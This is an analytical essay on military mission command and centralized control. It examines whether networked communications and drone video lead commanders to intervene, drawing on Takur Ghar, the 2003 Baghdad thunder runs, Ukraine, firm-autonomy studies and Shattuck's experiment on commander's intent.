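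Short orders don't prove that subordinates were free, however. The Australian Army Research Centre describes how the British corps in Germany in the 1970s and 1980s spent years preparing and exercising one detailed plan. Its commanders did not want a battalion commander to start showing initiative. An order can be brief because everybody has already rehearsed what it leaves out. Mission command still met considerable resistance in the British Army in the 1990s. Orders could therefore have become much longer by the 2003 Iraq war without leaving a battalion commander any less free than his predecessor twenty years earlier.

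Long orders don't prove control either. Storr describes the chief planner of a coalition headquarters in Afghanistan, who worked up to 16 hours a day and issued as many as ten short orders daily. Only about one in fifteen changed even a single infantry section's task. The regional commands had written their own campaign plans, largely in isolation, and told a visiting colleague of Storr's that the overall commander's plan was "useful" and "insightful". Much of the direction these headquarters produced seems to have had little effect.

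Storr blames digital technology for much, but not all, of the growth. After the Cold War, command posts no longer had to move often, which had been the main reason to keep them small. NATO's expansion and large coalitions supplied more officers to fill them, many without staff training. In 2003 one British brigade headquarters performed badly after growing well beyond its peacetime size. The army concluded that this headquarters had been too small and enlarged all its brigade headquarters, but Storr thinks the staff had needed better training.

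Fordham (2022) reached a similar view in a thesis on the wars of 1991 and 2003, based on interviews and research into the campaigns. Fordham attributes the growth of headquarters partly to a surge in the amount and complexity of information, and thinks it has slowed both commanders' decisions and the flow of information to subordinates. Over many years Storr has also asked officers whether headquarters are too large and their orders too complex and too slow. The Royal Signals Institution's *Something Rotten* (2026) calls the response strikingly consistent. Those are leading questions from a known critic, so the consistency adds little. Storr's direct observations are better evidence, although he chose what to record and gives few figures.

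The 2003 invasion also produced evidence on the other side. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Iraq, 2003*, a higher headquarters that had good information and wanted to micromanage often found it difficult because communications with units on the move or in built-up areas were not good enough. Units at or below what the Marines called the digital divide were also hard to reach. From 20 March to 9 April, events often overtook written orders before the staff could finish them. General McKiernan, who commanded the land forces, had noticed that first reports were so often wrong that it was better not to act on them.

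Stories of generals moving individual soldiers by video can be true of the same war, because the quality of the link varied so much. A raid near a large base, with a drone overhead, was far easier to direct than a battalion driving north. This variation gives some support to the critics, who could say that commanders held back in the invasion because poor links forced them to. McKiernan's caution about first reports supports the other side, since a better radio would not have removed that reason for restraint.

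### Firms with better data and better links

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms, where they can compare far more organizations. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and colleagues used data on roughly a thousand American and European manufacturers. They measured how much autonomy plant managers had to invest without approval from headquarters, to hire, and to make decisions about new products and marketing. They also measured how much say production workers had over their own work.

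The result depended on the kind of technology. Enterprise resource planning software, which combines data on things such as stocks, orders and production, was associated with more autonomy for plant managers. Computer-aided design and manufacturing was associated with more autonomy for workers. Internal data networks, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both.

A simple version of the theory behind the study shows why. Workers learn to handle the common problems and refer the unusual ones to a superior. Suppose that each step of learning costs *c* and reduces the share of problems a worker can't handle by a constant proportion, so that after *z* steps a share *e*^(−*z*) remains. If each referral costs *h*, the total cost is

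*cz* + *he*^(−*z*).

The cost is lowest when one more step of learning costs as much as it saves in referrals, so *c* = *he*^(−*z*). The share of problems referred to the superior is then *c*/*h*, as long as learning costs less than referral.

| Change | Cost of learning (*c*) | Cost of referral (*h*) | Share referred upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Better local information | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
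| Easier communication | 1 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Both | 0.5 | 2.5 | 20% |

A display lowers *c* by showing the captain a ford, and a text terminal lowers *h* by reaching headquarters in seconds. Modern military networks do both, and the net effect can be zero or go in either direction. So the officers who expected networks to push decisions down and those who complained that networks pulled them up may have been describing different parts of the same equipment. The F-14's radar mainly informed its crew, while the terminal in the vehicle of Burke's lieutenant mainly makes it easier to ask headquarters. Berntsen and colleagues' results fit this explanation too, since night sights and GPS receivers mostly informed the people using them.

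The firm study has weaknesses even as evidence about firms. Companies that already trusted their plant managers may have been more willing to buy planning software for them. To address this, the economists used firms' distance from where the software originated and regulatory differences in telecommunications costs, which affected adoption but probably had little to do with trust. Their results became stronger. The method is valid only if distance and regulation affected autonomy solely through the technology, which is hard to prove. Classifying the technologies also requires judgment, because planning software that informs a plant manager can also inform headquarters.

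The result is harder to apply to armies because the study measures standing authority, such as how much a plant manager may spend before asking. Critics of networks mostly describe a general taking over a particular decision, which can happen without any change to the army's standing rules. In the formula, a problem reaches the superior only if the subordinate sends it up, so it covers the lieutenant who keeps asking permission but not the general who sees something on a screen and picks the bomb himself. Easier observation would tend to raise the number of decisions made at the top above *c*/*h*.

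Plant managers also don't face an enemy trying to cut their telephone lines. A firm that relies on referring decisions to superiors may lose some money when its network fails for a day, but an Army company under fire may be unable to wait that long for a decision. The study therefore gives good reason to ask what kind of help a new system provides and to whom, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how many decisions the Army's next network will shift between levels of command.

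### Causes other than technology

The French army of the 1930s centralized command without drones or trackers, so networks cannot be the whole explanation for centralization. *Eliminating Micromanagement and Embracing a Mission Command Culture* (DeLeon, 2021) describes the army's "methodical battle", in which infantry advanced behind artillery fire to an intermediate objective, stopped while the guns adjusted, and then advanced again. Senior commanders kept tight control to coordinate the infantry and artillery, and the high command did not tolerate dissent from its doctrine.

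DeLeon, an Army captain, thinks the U.S. Army inherited some of this from the French, and that risk aversion and rigid schooling also cause micromanagement. New technology then lets commanders keep decisions at a higher level than necessary. He says in the preface that his frustration as a junior officer inspired the thesis, so it is more useful for suggesting causes than for judging how much each one matters.

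Peacetime bureaucracy is a better-supported explanation. In an article for War Room, two retired colonels, Orsi and Mundell, analysed 52 Army War College student papers on mission command and found recurring complaints about overly bureaucratic procedures in garrison. Soldiers, for instance, had to fill in a risk-planning worksheet before travelling for leisure. Senior commanders and sergeants major in focus groups also showed little confidence that captains, majors and mid-level sergeants knew how to run training at home. People who choose to write about mission command are probably more annoyed by paperwork than the average officer, but the worksheet was a real requirement that had nothing to do with live video.

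However, part of the garrison problem resembles the effect of a network. War Room points out that commanders struggle to micromanage units spread over kilometres of country, but are strongly tempted to do so in barracks, where everyone is close by. A live feed makes a distant platoon almost as easy to watch as one across the parade ground, so networks may have brought some of the micromanagement found in barracks into the field.

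Money also affects how much armies centralize. When budgets were tight in the 1990s and again in the 2010s, the Army centralized the planning of training, according to The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads*. It turned to digital simulation and to training schedules that higher authorities imposed on units before they deployed. Stewart likewise notes that a centralized force is relatively cheap to run and quick to train, while one that can delegate needs years of investment in people. Neither source provides measurements, but communications improved steadily over these decades, whereas the pressure to centralize training seems to have risen when money ran short.

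Career incentives are a strong candidate explanation for intervention, as the 1984 survey suggests. According to War Room, the Army's reflex after a mishap is to write a checklist and make the whole chain of command approve similar activities in future. Fear for one's career is older than networks, so it can't by itself explain an increase in intervention, but it helps explain why a commander with a new screen would use it to check on people. Storr notes that armies choose their generals almost entirely in peacetime, by peacetime criteria, which would favour officers who avoid visible mistakes.

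Low tolerance of casualties is harder to test separately. If it were the main cause, commanders would concentrate on decisions that could kill soldiers or civilians and leave the rest alone. Singer's four-star general, who chose a bomb because he expected to answer for civilian deaths, fits this pattern well. The travel worksheet also fits, since its purpose is to manage risk to off-duty soldiers. The messages to the soldier in Louisiana and the daily storyboards of patrols that had already returned fit poorly. Fear of casualties probably explains many of the most dramatic interventions, but much less of the routine supervision that officers complain about.

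Counterinsurgency gave headquarters both the motive and the time to interfere. A small patrol in a town can cause a political crisis, and there may be only a few such patrols to watch on a given night. A British account on the military website Wavell Room blames campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan for static, bloated headquarters that planned and controlled too much. It also says new technology let ministers and senior officers in Britain reach directly down to the tactical level, and cites General Lamb's warning of a creep from "Mission Command to Mission Control".

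Comparing the invasion of Iraq with the occupation doesn't cleanly separate this cause from technology, even though many of the same forces took part in both, because the communications links changed along with the type of war. Headquarters stopped moving, drones multiplied, and more units operated from fixed bases with better communications. Commanders may have intervened more because the rules were stricter and the politics more delicate, or just because better links let them. A clean test would need a static campaign with poor links or a fast one with good links, and the war in Ukraine may eventually provide the second.

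In principle, national habits are easier to separate from technology because allies often fight with similar equipment. In *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?* (2009), Stewart compared studies from several armies. In the early 1990s, Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 statements of intent from American brigade and battalion exercises. Only eight explained the higher-level goals, and more than a third of the content described the plan, which the rest of the order already covered. British and Australian officers in separate surveys ranked those goals much higher. When another researcher asked 30 British and 30 American officers what mattered most to them as commanders, over 80 percent of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. About 40 percent of the Americans chose the intent, and roughly 30 percent chose the task.

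These differences fit Alberts and Hayes's finding about the length of British and American orders in the Cold War. They also appeared before Blue Force Tracker and widespread drone video, so those systems can't have caused them. The comparison isn't fair, though, because Klein studied what Americans wrote in exercises, while the British and Australian surveys recorded what officers said they valued. The exercises also lacked a working division or corps above the brigade, which may be why so few statements mentioned the higher headquarters' goals. Stewart treats the national difference as a hypothesis for others to test.

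He also says that soldiers may expect and prefer detailed direction, especially when the risk is high, unless their army trains them otherwise. Some of what looks like intervention may therefore begin with a request from subordinates, a cause that discussions of meddling generals tend to leave out.

Finally, a commander can loosen control over time even if the network stays the same. One of the officers Stewart interviewed took over a formation at a very sensitive stage of an operation. At first he and his staff supervised its units closely and occasionally intervened. Once he was confident that the units were capable and understood his intent, he reduced the supervision and returned his headquarters to its main work. Armies that move officers to new posts every year or two keep restarting this process, and a live link gives each new commander many ways to act on doubts about the units.

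## What intervention does to results

Even if connected commanders intervene more, they may be right to. Judging that requires cases whose records show who could see what, who decided and what happened next. Two such cases come from American operations early in the wars after 2001. In Afghanistan, a headquarters with drone video took control of a mountaintop fight from an officer within sight of it. In Baghdad, a general with a live map watched a subordinate go beyond his orders and let him continue.

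### Takur Ghar, March 2002

Early on 4 March 2002, during Operation Anaconda, an American helicopter tried to land a reconnaissance team on Takur Ghar, a snow-covered Afghan mountain about 10,000 feet high. Al-Qaeda fighters had dug in on the summit, and seven Americans died there that day. *Pitfalls of Technology* (Milani, 2003) gives a detailed account of who controlled the fight. Milani, an Army officer who investigated the battle, interviewed most of the participants and climbed the mountain with the team's leader three weeks later, then compared the participants' statements with radio logs, video and forensic evidence.

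Four headquarters were following the team of six Navy SEALs and an Air Force controller. For this operation the team belonged to a reconnaissance task force, whose commander was in a vehicle within sight of the mountain. His superior commanded a joint special operations task force, whose staff was on an island off Oman, more than a thousand miles away. The other two headquarters were the SEALs' parent headquarters and the 10th Mountain Division, which was running the wider battle.

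The worst decision of the night was made locally. The team had planned to land lower down and climb for about four hours in the dark. An air strike and then an engine fault used up too much of the night, so the leader asked for a day's delay. But he radioed the SEALs' parent headquarters instead of the reconnaissance commander, so neither that commander nor the staff in Oman took part in what followed. The parent headquarters neither granted nor refused the delay, and reminded him how much the operation needed the observation post. He and the aircrew then chose to land on the summit, which broke a basic rule of reconnaissance. They trusted aerial images and a gunship's sensors, which had shown nobody there. A supervisor who knew about the change might have stopped it.

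A rocket hit the helicopter as it touched down at about three in the morning, and Petty Officer Neil Roberts fell out when the pilot pulled away. The helicopter crash-landed seven kilometres off. A gunship crew saw an infrared light flashing on the summit with eight to ten people around it. About as many survivors were at the crash site, and they had also switched on a flashing infrared light, so headquarters confused the two places.

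The reconnaissance commander quickly worked out that Roberts was the only American on the summit. He planned to have the gunship fire on parts of the mountain so that Roberts could break away, and then to land the rest of the team. The gunship's crew refused to fire because they could not rule out that other Americans were near Roberts, so the plan failed for reasons unrelated to Oman.

Early in the fight, the special operations commander told him to hand control to the staff in Oman, mainly because they could watch Predator drone video and he could not. But the first live video of the summit arrived nearly an hour and a half after Roberts fell, at about the time Roberts died.

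| Local time | What happened on the summit |
|---|---|
| About 3:00 | Roberts falls from the helicopter, with no drone overhead |
| 4:27 | Video shows someone, almost certainly Roberts, knocked to the ground |
| 4:58 | The rest of his team lands to rescue him |
| 5:20 | The team withdraws with two wounded, leaving its Air Force controller for dead |
| About 6:15 | A helicopter carrying Rangers lands in the same place and comes under fire |

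The staff in Oman had the video but had to give their orders by satellite radio, which worked badly that night. The Rangers, a reserve force for emergencies, left their base thinking they would guard the crashed helicopter. While they were in the air, headquarters sent an order to land away from the summit. The order passed through several relays, and the crews either misunderstood it or never received it. The leading helicopter landed where the enemy had already fired on two others. Four men died on board or while getting out, and a medic later died of his wounds, so five of the seven deaths followed from that landing.

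Milani argues, probably rightly, that the reconnaissance commander would have insisted on a safer landing place and could have said so over the more reliable short-range radio. At a review in May 2002, the special operations commander also conceded that it would probably have been better to leave the man on the spot in control. But the staff in Oman had made the right decision about where to land, and the message failed to get through. Takur Ghar is therefore better evidence against taking control from a distance when communications are poor than against the judgment of distant commanders.

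Help from a distance was also useful that morning. The staff in Oman saw the Rangers' helicopter go down and made sure the next one got clearer instructions. It landed ten more Rangers 800 metres away and over 2,000 feet below the summit. They climbed for more than two hours, then joined the assault that took the peak. Thompson's *Phantom of Takur Ghar* reports that the Predator's crew gave the troops on the mountain close air support. When telephone trouble kept the SEALs from reaching their own operations centre, they called their command centre in Virginia, which passed their pick-up coordinates to Oman and Bagram.

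The video misled the people who relied on it. The drone was flying more than a mile above the summit, and Milani compares its infrared picture to 20/200 eyesight, the American threshold for legal blindness. Officers at two headquarters watched a man die while stalking a bunker and were sure he was Roberts. A senior officer told the story at Roberts's memorial service. Forensic evidence showed that Roberts had died much earlier. The man in the video was an al-Qaeda fighter wearing trousers from Roberts's pack.

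Milani could not establish who had been firing at that fighter from the bunker. It may have been Sergeant John Chapman, the Air Force controller whom the SEALs had left for dead. Officials later concluded that Chapman had survived and fought on alone for about 45 minutes, and he received the Medal of Honor posthumously in 2018. If the officials are right, staff at several headquarters watched Chapman fighting and mistook him for the enemy.

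The Department of Defense's *Executive Summary of the Battle of Takur Ghar* (2002) attributes the Rangers' landing to faulty aircraft communications and omits the transfer of control, although Milani was one of its two authors. The Pentagon released it four days after the commander made his concession. A short public account of seven deaths could have omitted the transfer for several reasons, but anyone who had only the summary would not know that Takur Ghar was a case of intervention.

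### Baghdad, April 2003

The American "thunder runs" were armoured drives into Baghdad at the end of the 2003 invasion. In the first, on 5 April, a force with 30 tanks fought through the west of the city to the airport in two hours and twenty minutes, with one soldier killed. According to Carlson's *Thunder Run in Baghdad, 2003*, the brigade commander, Colonel David Perkins, then wanted to go back with two tank battalions, take the government district and stay there. Lieutenant General William Wallace, two levels above him at V Corps, rejected the plan on 6 April because he feared that the Iraqis would cut the supply road and strand the tanks in a city of five million people. He ordered a shorter run, to the highway interchange used in the first one and back.

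Perkins told his battalion commanders to be ready to spend the night, and privately set four conditions for proposing that they stay. The brigade had to reach the centre without getting stuck, hold defensible ground there, keep the supply road open, and have enough fuel and ammunition to last.

The column set off at 6 a.m. on 7 April. About an hour later Perkins radioed the assistant division commander, Brigadier General Lloyd Austin, to say that resistance was lighter than before and that he could meet his conditions. Austin didn't give a clear answer. He said he would inform the division commander, Major General Buford Blount, and told Perkins to keep going and see how the fight developed. Shortly after seven the tanks turned toward the palaces.

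Wallace saw them make the turn on his Blue Force Tracker screen. The system updated a ground vehicle's position every five minutes or 800 metres, according to *Network Centric Warfare Case Study* (Tisserand, 2006). So Wallace learned of the turn quickly, but the symbols did not show why Perkins had made it. He asked Blount, who explained. After a long silence Wallace said, "Go ahead, I trust your judgment." In McMullen's checkpoint case, headquarters asked much the same question and then stopped the move.

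Wallace and Blount also gave Perkins practical help. Wallace offered to clear the change with higher headquarters. At 10:16 Blount sent another battalion to defend one of the three interchanges on the supply road, which freed Perkins's infantry to concentrate on the other two. A better view of the battle can help a superior send what a subordinate lacks without taking over any of the subordinate's decisions.

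The plan came close to failing. Perkins had given himself until ten o'clock to decide whether to ask to stay, but at ten his infantry was still fighting for the interchanges. Iraqi fighters also ambushed the first supply convoy, destroying five trucks and killing two soldiers, and one company was critically short of ammunition. Perkins later said that a formal weighing of the factors would probably have favored leaving. He had his tank crews switch off their engines to save fuel, and waited. Supplies arrived a few hours before sunset, and by early evening Wallace had approved the overnight stay, a choice described in a V Corps review that July as having "seemed unthinkable one day and obvious the next". According to Perkins, interviewed in *Remembering the 3rd Infantry Division's Thunder Runs* (Garamone, 2004), organized resistance ended two days later.

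Carlson presents the episode as a model of mission command, and in most respects it is. But it's debatable whether Perkins acted within his commander's intent. Seizing the palaces served the larger purpose of bringing down the regime, yet Wallace had refused that very proposal the day before. Perkins asked again only once he was on the road, and the turn was under way before Wallace could respond. An order to withdraw would have sent the tanks back along a highway where fighting continued, so some of Wallace's restraint may have been a sensible response to a move Perkins had already made. If the supplies had not got through, historians would probably compare Perkins to Steinmetz.

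Tisserand credits live tracking and satellite radio with making the thunder runs more effective. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which was promoting network-centric warfare, sponsored the study, and the study does not compare the brigade with a similar one that lacked the equipment. The tracker showed Wallace where the tanks were, but Blount could have told him that by telephone.

The same study has a better example of a network helping a subordinate. A few days earlier, Lieutenant Colonel Marcone's battalion was holding a bridge over the Euphrates so that another brigade could cross. His display showed that the brigade would be late. He expected the Iraqis to counterattack in the meantime, so he changed his battalion's task from holding a bridgehead to a hasty defence, and it beat off a major attack. The brigade's radios were of limited use over such distances. Marcone made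 the decision himself, using information that an officer in his position in 1991 would probably not have had.

### Directing small units in Ukraine

Since 2022, officers on both sides in Ukraine have directed small groups of soldiers while watching them on drone video. An officer in a basement a few kilometres behind the line can guide an assault group by radio from one trench to the next. Shared battle software, of which Ukraine's Delta system is the best known, shows reported enemy positions on a map that several levels of command can open.

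Such close direction makes sense on a battlefield this small. *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026) describes a volunteer platoon that entered a tree line one kilometre long near Pokrovsk on 5 January 2025. A drone can see most of a position that size, while the soldiers under the trees may see only a few metres. An officer watching the video can warn them about someone crawling toward the far end, and for the next minute or two he knows more than they do about what is most likely to kill them. He may also know the soldiers and the ground, and he can speak to the platoon directly, which the staff in Oman could not do reliably. A general watching the same video from much farther back has fewer of these advantages.

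Some of the new software centralizes only one decision. Hryfon Zakhid, a mobile app, lets a single operator with a tablet assign targets to drone crews in real time, without radio (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen*). The crews still fly the drones. This should keep two crews from chasing the same vehicle while another gets away, and it illustrates, on a small scale, the argument that somebody has to allocate scarce weapons.

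Ukrainian officers have been much more critical of control from the very top. In *Ukraine's military leadership shake-up* (Mukhina, 2026), the front-line officer Yurii Butusov says that the army used to be run from above in "manual mode". Major General Mykhailo Drapatyi, who became commander-in-chief in July 2026, has begun to share that power. He has created new regional commands and reduced the number of reports, though Butusov still sees gaps. By September, Drapatyi had also cancelled more than 30 General Staff orders, many of them left over from the trench fighting of 2016 to 2020 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top commander scrapped more than 30 obsolete General Staff orders*).

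It is too early to say what these changes have done to results. Terajima (2026), in *100 days in, what changed for Ukraine's soldiers under Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi?*, reports that Ukraine was regaining ground in northern Donetsk Oblast when Drapatyi reached his hundredth day in office. But a hundred days is a short time, and much else was changing.

Ukraine's army has also admitted that many of its officers learned to command only once they were at war. Mukhina (2026) describes a General Staff review in which subordinates rate their commanders anonymously. Commanders who fall short get extra training and may lose their posts if they don't improve. Senior officers have a good reason to supervise inexperienced subordinates closely, so some of the old "manual mode" may have been a response to weak subordinates as well as a cause of them.

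Electronic jamming limits how far anyone can command by video. Some drones avoid it by trailing a fibre-optic cable, and others can finish an attack without a link, but the infantry still need to hear their commander. When they lose contact, they have only their last instructions and what they can see. In the example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, losing the link hurt closely watched subordinates most. Ukrainian platoons may differ, since they lose their links often enough to get practice working without them.

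### Headquarters as targets

A headquarters that directs a fight closely must keep sending orders and questions, and an enemy with direction-finding equipment can trace radio transmissions to their source. A headquarters emits little radio signal while watching a broadcast video feed, but it has to transmit to send orders in response. Vehicles, aerials and mobile telephones also reveal its location. In 2022 Ukrainian forces repeatedly struck Russian command posts around the airfield at Chornobaivka, near Kherson.

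On 7 April, while Perkins was in Baghdad, an Iraqi missile hit his brigade's operations centre south of the city, killing five people and wounding about 20, as Garamone reports. The centre lost its communications. Perkins's forward command post took over directing air and artillery support, and the brigade's executive officer had a makeshift centre working within 45 minutes. The battalions kept fighting in the meantime because they already knew what Perkins wanted. They would have had a harder time if the centre had been choosing their positions.

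Armies can protect a headquarters by making it smaller, moving it often, burying it, or running cable to aerials some distance away. Moving and hiding are easier with a small staff, so the growth that Storr observed in British headquarters now looks dangerous as well as wasteful. A small staff can't supervise many units in detail, which pushes an army toward delegation even if its generals would prefer not to delegate. But an officer with one screen in a basement is also hard to find, and he can still direct a single platoon closely.

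### The ELICIT experiments

Laboratory experimenters can decide who may share information with whom, which nobody can do in a war. The best-known experiments on networked command use ELICIT, a computer game that the Pentagon's Command and Control Research Program developed. The program also published Alberts and Hayes's book, so it had a stake in the result.

In the standard version, seventeen players try to work out who is planning an imaginary terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The answer is scattered across 68 short statements. Each player gets two at the start, another after five minutes and a fourth after ten. Nobody can solve the puzzle alone, but players can pass statements to each other or post them on shared pages.

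The experimenters compare two ways of organizing the players. In the hierarchy, a coordinator oversees four teams, each with a leader and three members. Each team handles one of the four questions. Members can open only their own team's page, while the coordinator can open all of them. Researchers call the other kind of group an "edge" organization, after Alberts and Hayes. It has no leaders, and everyone can open every page. The game records what each player shares, when each submits an answer, and how much of the answer is correct.

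Edge groups generally did better in the early comparisons, particularly on speed. In later experiments at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School that included trust as a factor, a hierarchy was the safer choice when players mistrusted one another. This fits Alberts and Hayes's own view that pushing decisions down requires trust.

But the edge group starts with a large advantage in access to evidence. A team of four receives 16 of the 68 statements. If nobody passes anything between teams, its members never see more than 24 percent of the evidence, while an edge group that posts everything can see all of it. The basic comparison therefore has the same flaw as the naval experiment in Korea. Experimenters could correct it by keeping the leaders and opening every page to everyone. Each run also needs seventeen people to produce one group result, so large samples are hard to collect.

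The puzzle is more like the work of an intelligence staff than a fight. Its one right answer doesn't change while the players look for it, and no opponent plants false statements or cuts the connection. Players don't have to move at the same moment or compete for a ford, so the game leaves out the coordination problem that is the best argument for closer control. It also has no superior who can overrule a player's answer, so the experiments don't test intervention, though they are fair evidence that restricting who sees what can slow a group down.

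### Why the record misleads

The military investigated Takur Ghar with great care. Milani took evidence to the FBI and to military pathologists, and the Pentagon briefed reporters on the findings (*Background briefing on the Report of the Battle of Takur Ghar*, 2002). Nobody investigates this thoroughly when a staff officer with drone video moves a landing site and everyone comes home, and a successful intervention like that probably gets no more than a line in a log.

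A commander's decision not to intervene is more likely to be recorded when it works. Carlson's chapter appears in the Combat Studies Institute's *16 cases of mission command* (2013), an Army press collection with a foreword by Perkins himself. The second thunder run launched its leaders' careers, according to Army Times' *The stars born on Highway 8* (2023), and Perkins told the story again in 2026 on the Modern War Institute's podcast *The 2003 Battle of Baghdad*. A colonel who lost a battalion after his general trusted him would get fewer invitations to tell his story. Exceptions, such as Dayan's candid account of the brigade that stood idle in the Sinai in 1956, are rare.

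This kind of selection can create a strong pattern where none exists. Suppose commanders intervene in 1,000 operations and hold back in another 1,000, and 10 percent fail in each group, so intervention makes no difference. Suppose also that historians write up half of the failures that followed intervention but few of the successes, and do roughly the reverse when commanders held back.

| | Failures written up | Successes written up | Failure rate in the books |
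|---|---|---|---|
| Commander intervened | 50 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 83% |
| Commander held back | 10 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 17% |

A reader of those 120 case studies would conclude that intervention is disastrous. The figures are invented, but the literature on mission command probably leans toward that conclusion, because most of it comes from officers who want to warn against micromanagement or teach initiative.

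Even with complete records, intervention could look harmful when it helps, because commanders tend to step in when an operation is difficult or already going wrong. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than people at home because they are sicker. Suppose there are 100 hard operations and 100 easy ones, and intervention cuts the failure rate from 40 to 30 percent in the hard ones and from 10 to 5 percent in the easy ones. If commanders intervene in 80 of the hard operations and 20 of the easy ones, 25 of the 100 operations with intervention fail, compared with 16 of the 100 without it.

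For a fair comparison, researchers would first have to list operations without knowing their results, for example every company raid over six months for which a headquarters had live video. For each operation, they would have to record what every headquarters could see at each moment and what it did. They would have to record orders, questions and offers of help separately, because Blount's extra battalion and the takeover from Oman were different kinds of intervention. Someone who didn't know the outcome would also have to rate how hard each operation was.

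Equipment faults could provide a natural experiment. If a video feed breaks down for mechanical reasons, headquarters is much less able to intervene, while the mission stays as hard as before. Jamming is less useful because the enemy is likely to jam the attacks that worry him most.

Armies could also run a randomized trial at their training centres, where instructors already record most of what happens. They could draw lots to decide which commanders get live video of their companies, and set them all the same tasks against the same opposing force. Distinguishing a failure rate of 30 percent from one of 20 percent would require about 290 missions in each group by the usual statistical standards, so the trial would have to use company and platoon tasks instead of whole brigade battles. The instructors should also cut every communications link in some of the later missions, since captains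 who have had close direction may do well until they lose it.

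## How well a statement of intent is understood

Advocates of mission command expect a short statement of the commander's intent to guide a company commander when communications fail, even in situations that nobody planned for. In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, an American officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, tested whether it does. The company commanders in his study did what their battalion commanders wanted in about a third of cases. Critics of intent statements still quote that figure, though it depends heavily on how he counted.

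### Shattuck's experiment

*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes an exercise with the commanders of four active-duty battalions and four company commanders from each. Each battalion received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. Its staff had a week to turn this into a battalion order with a statement of intent. The company commanders then had another week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They thought they were only practising writing orders.

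Shattuck then read the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, it finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the intent statement held enough information to guide the company in both cases. Each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders reasoned through the same surprises aloud on video, and their battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each answer matched his intent.

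Sixteen company commanders each responded to two unexpected situations, giving 32 answers. Their battalion commanders accepted 17, but Shattuck rejected six of those. In three, the company commander chose to stay put because he had misread the situation, and his answer matched his superior's only by chance. In the other three, the two answers differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted his subordinate's because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

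| Way of counting | Matches out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion commanders' own judgment | 17 | 53% |
| Without the three coincidences | 14 | 44% |
| Without the three lenient judgments as well | 11 | 34% |

The successful company commanders first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting.

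The unsuccessful company commanders generally didn't mention the intent at all. One also ordered a move he had no time to complete, so the enemy would have caught his company in the flank. A few refused to act without more information, and others kept to their assigned mission when a major event nearby threatened the battalion's purpose. In some cases the battalion and company commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant. Better drafting might have helped with those disagreements, but it couldn't have prevented tactical errors such as the mistimed move.

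The sample is small. Even if the 32 answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to just over 50 percent. They weren't independent, because each officer gave two and only four battalions took part. The exercise took place in garrison, where nobody was tired or frightened and nobody could see the terrain. Shattuck also chose surprises that the plan didn't cover, so the results are weak evidence of how well subordinates understand an order when things go roughly as expected.

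The most serious limit is that no comparison group worked from detailed orders. Captains with detailed orders might well have done worse, because such orders give them nothing to go on once the plan has failed. Shattuck and Woods cite an earlier study of technicians using a computerized expert system, in which the correct solution departed from the planned procedure in 78 percent of cases. There was also no group of companies that received the same order without the intent paragraph, so nobody can tell whether the paragraph raised the rate of matches from 10 percent to 34 percent or made no difference.

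*Command Style and Team Performance in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks* (Clancy, Elliot and colleagues, 2003), a laboratory study, supplies part of the missing comparison. Teams of a leader and two subordinates fought a simulated forest fire. Some leaders had to order specific actions, while others had to communicate their intentions and let the subordinates choose the actions. The teams given intentions did markedly better, shared the mental work more evenly and made more use of what the subordinates could see. A three-person team fighting a simulated fire differs greatly from a battalion facing an enemy, but the result is a reason not to treat Shattuck's 34 percent as evidence for detailed orders.

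### Bounding a problem or solving it

Canadian defence scientist Keith Stewart thinks Shattuck's test was stricter than mission command requires. Suppose the battalion commander at the river hears that the stone bridge is down and expects the captain to use the ford. The captain instead covers the valley road from a bend on the near bank, and no enemy vehicle reaches the mill. Under Shattuck's method, this would be a mismatch, even though the captain fulfilled the commander's intent.

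Stewart explains the difference with two terms from Alberts and Hayes. In a problem-solving approach, the commander has an answer in mind and directs subordinates toward it. In a problem-bounding approach, he sets limits and accepts any answer within them. The battalion commanders in the experiment seem to have compared each response with their own preferred course of action. Stewart suspects that in the three lenient cases they recognised a different but acceptable answer, and that some of the 15 rejected answers may also have fallen within the intent.

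This seems right about the three lenient cases, which would bring the figure back to 14 out of 32. It's hard to say how many of the other 15 deserve the same treatment. The company that would have exposed its flank doesn't, whatever its battalion commander had in mind. A fairer test would be whether the subordinate's orders use the available forces to best serve the commander's intent, as Hone, Whitworth and Farmilo later proposed. They had not yet tried this test when Stewart reviewed their work.

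The stricter test is still useful because neighbouring units often need to predict one another's actions. If two companies each have an independent 34 percent chance of doing what the commander expects, the chance that both do so is only about 12 percent. That hardly matters if they are defending separate valleys, but it could be disastrous if one is supposed to hold while the other withdraws.

The three coincidences create the opposite problem, because an observer who saw only what those companies did would have thought their commanders understood the intent. People can also understand an intent and still choose a bad way to serve it, and *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) finds that AI models do this too.

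### What commanders write

Some intent statements are hard to use because they mostly describe the plan. The 97 that the psychologist Gary Klein collected from the U.S. Army ran from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. *Commander's Intent Redux* (Rolls, 2025) reports the same range for 35 statements and adds that only 19 percent stated the mission's purpose. That percentage probably comes from the larger collection, since 18 out of 97 rounds to 19 percent and no whole number out of 35 does. The 35 statements that Stewart compared with British and Australian surveys came from Klein's more detailed analysis.

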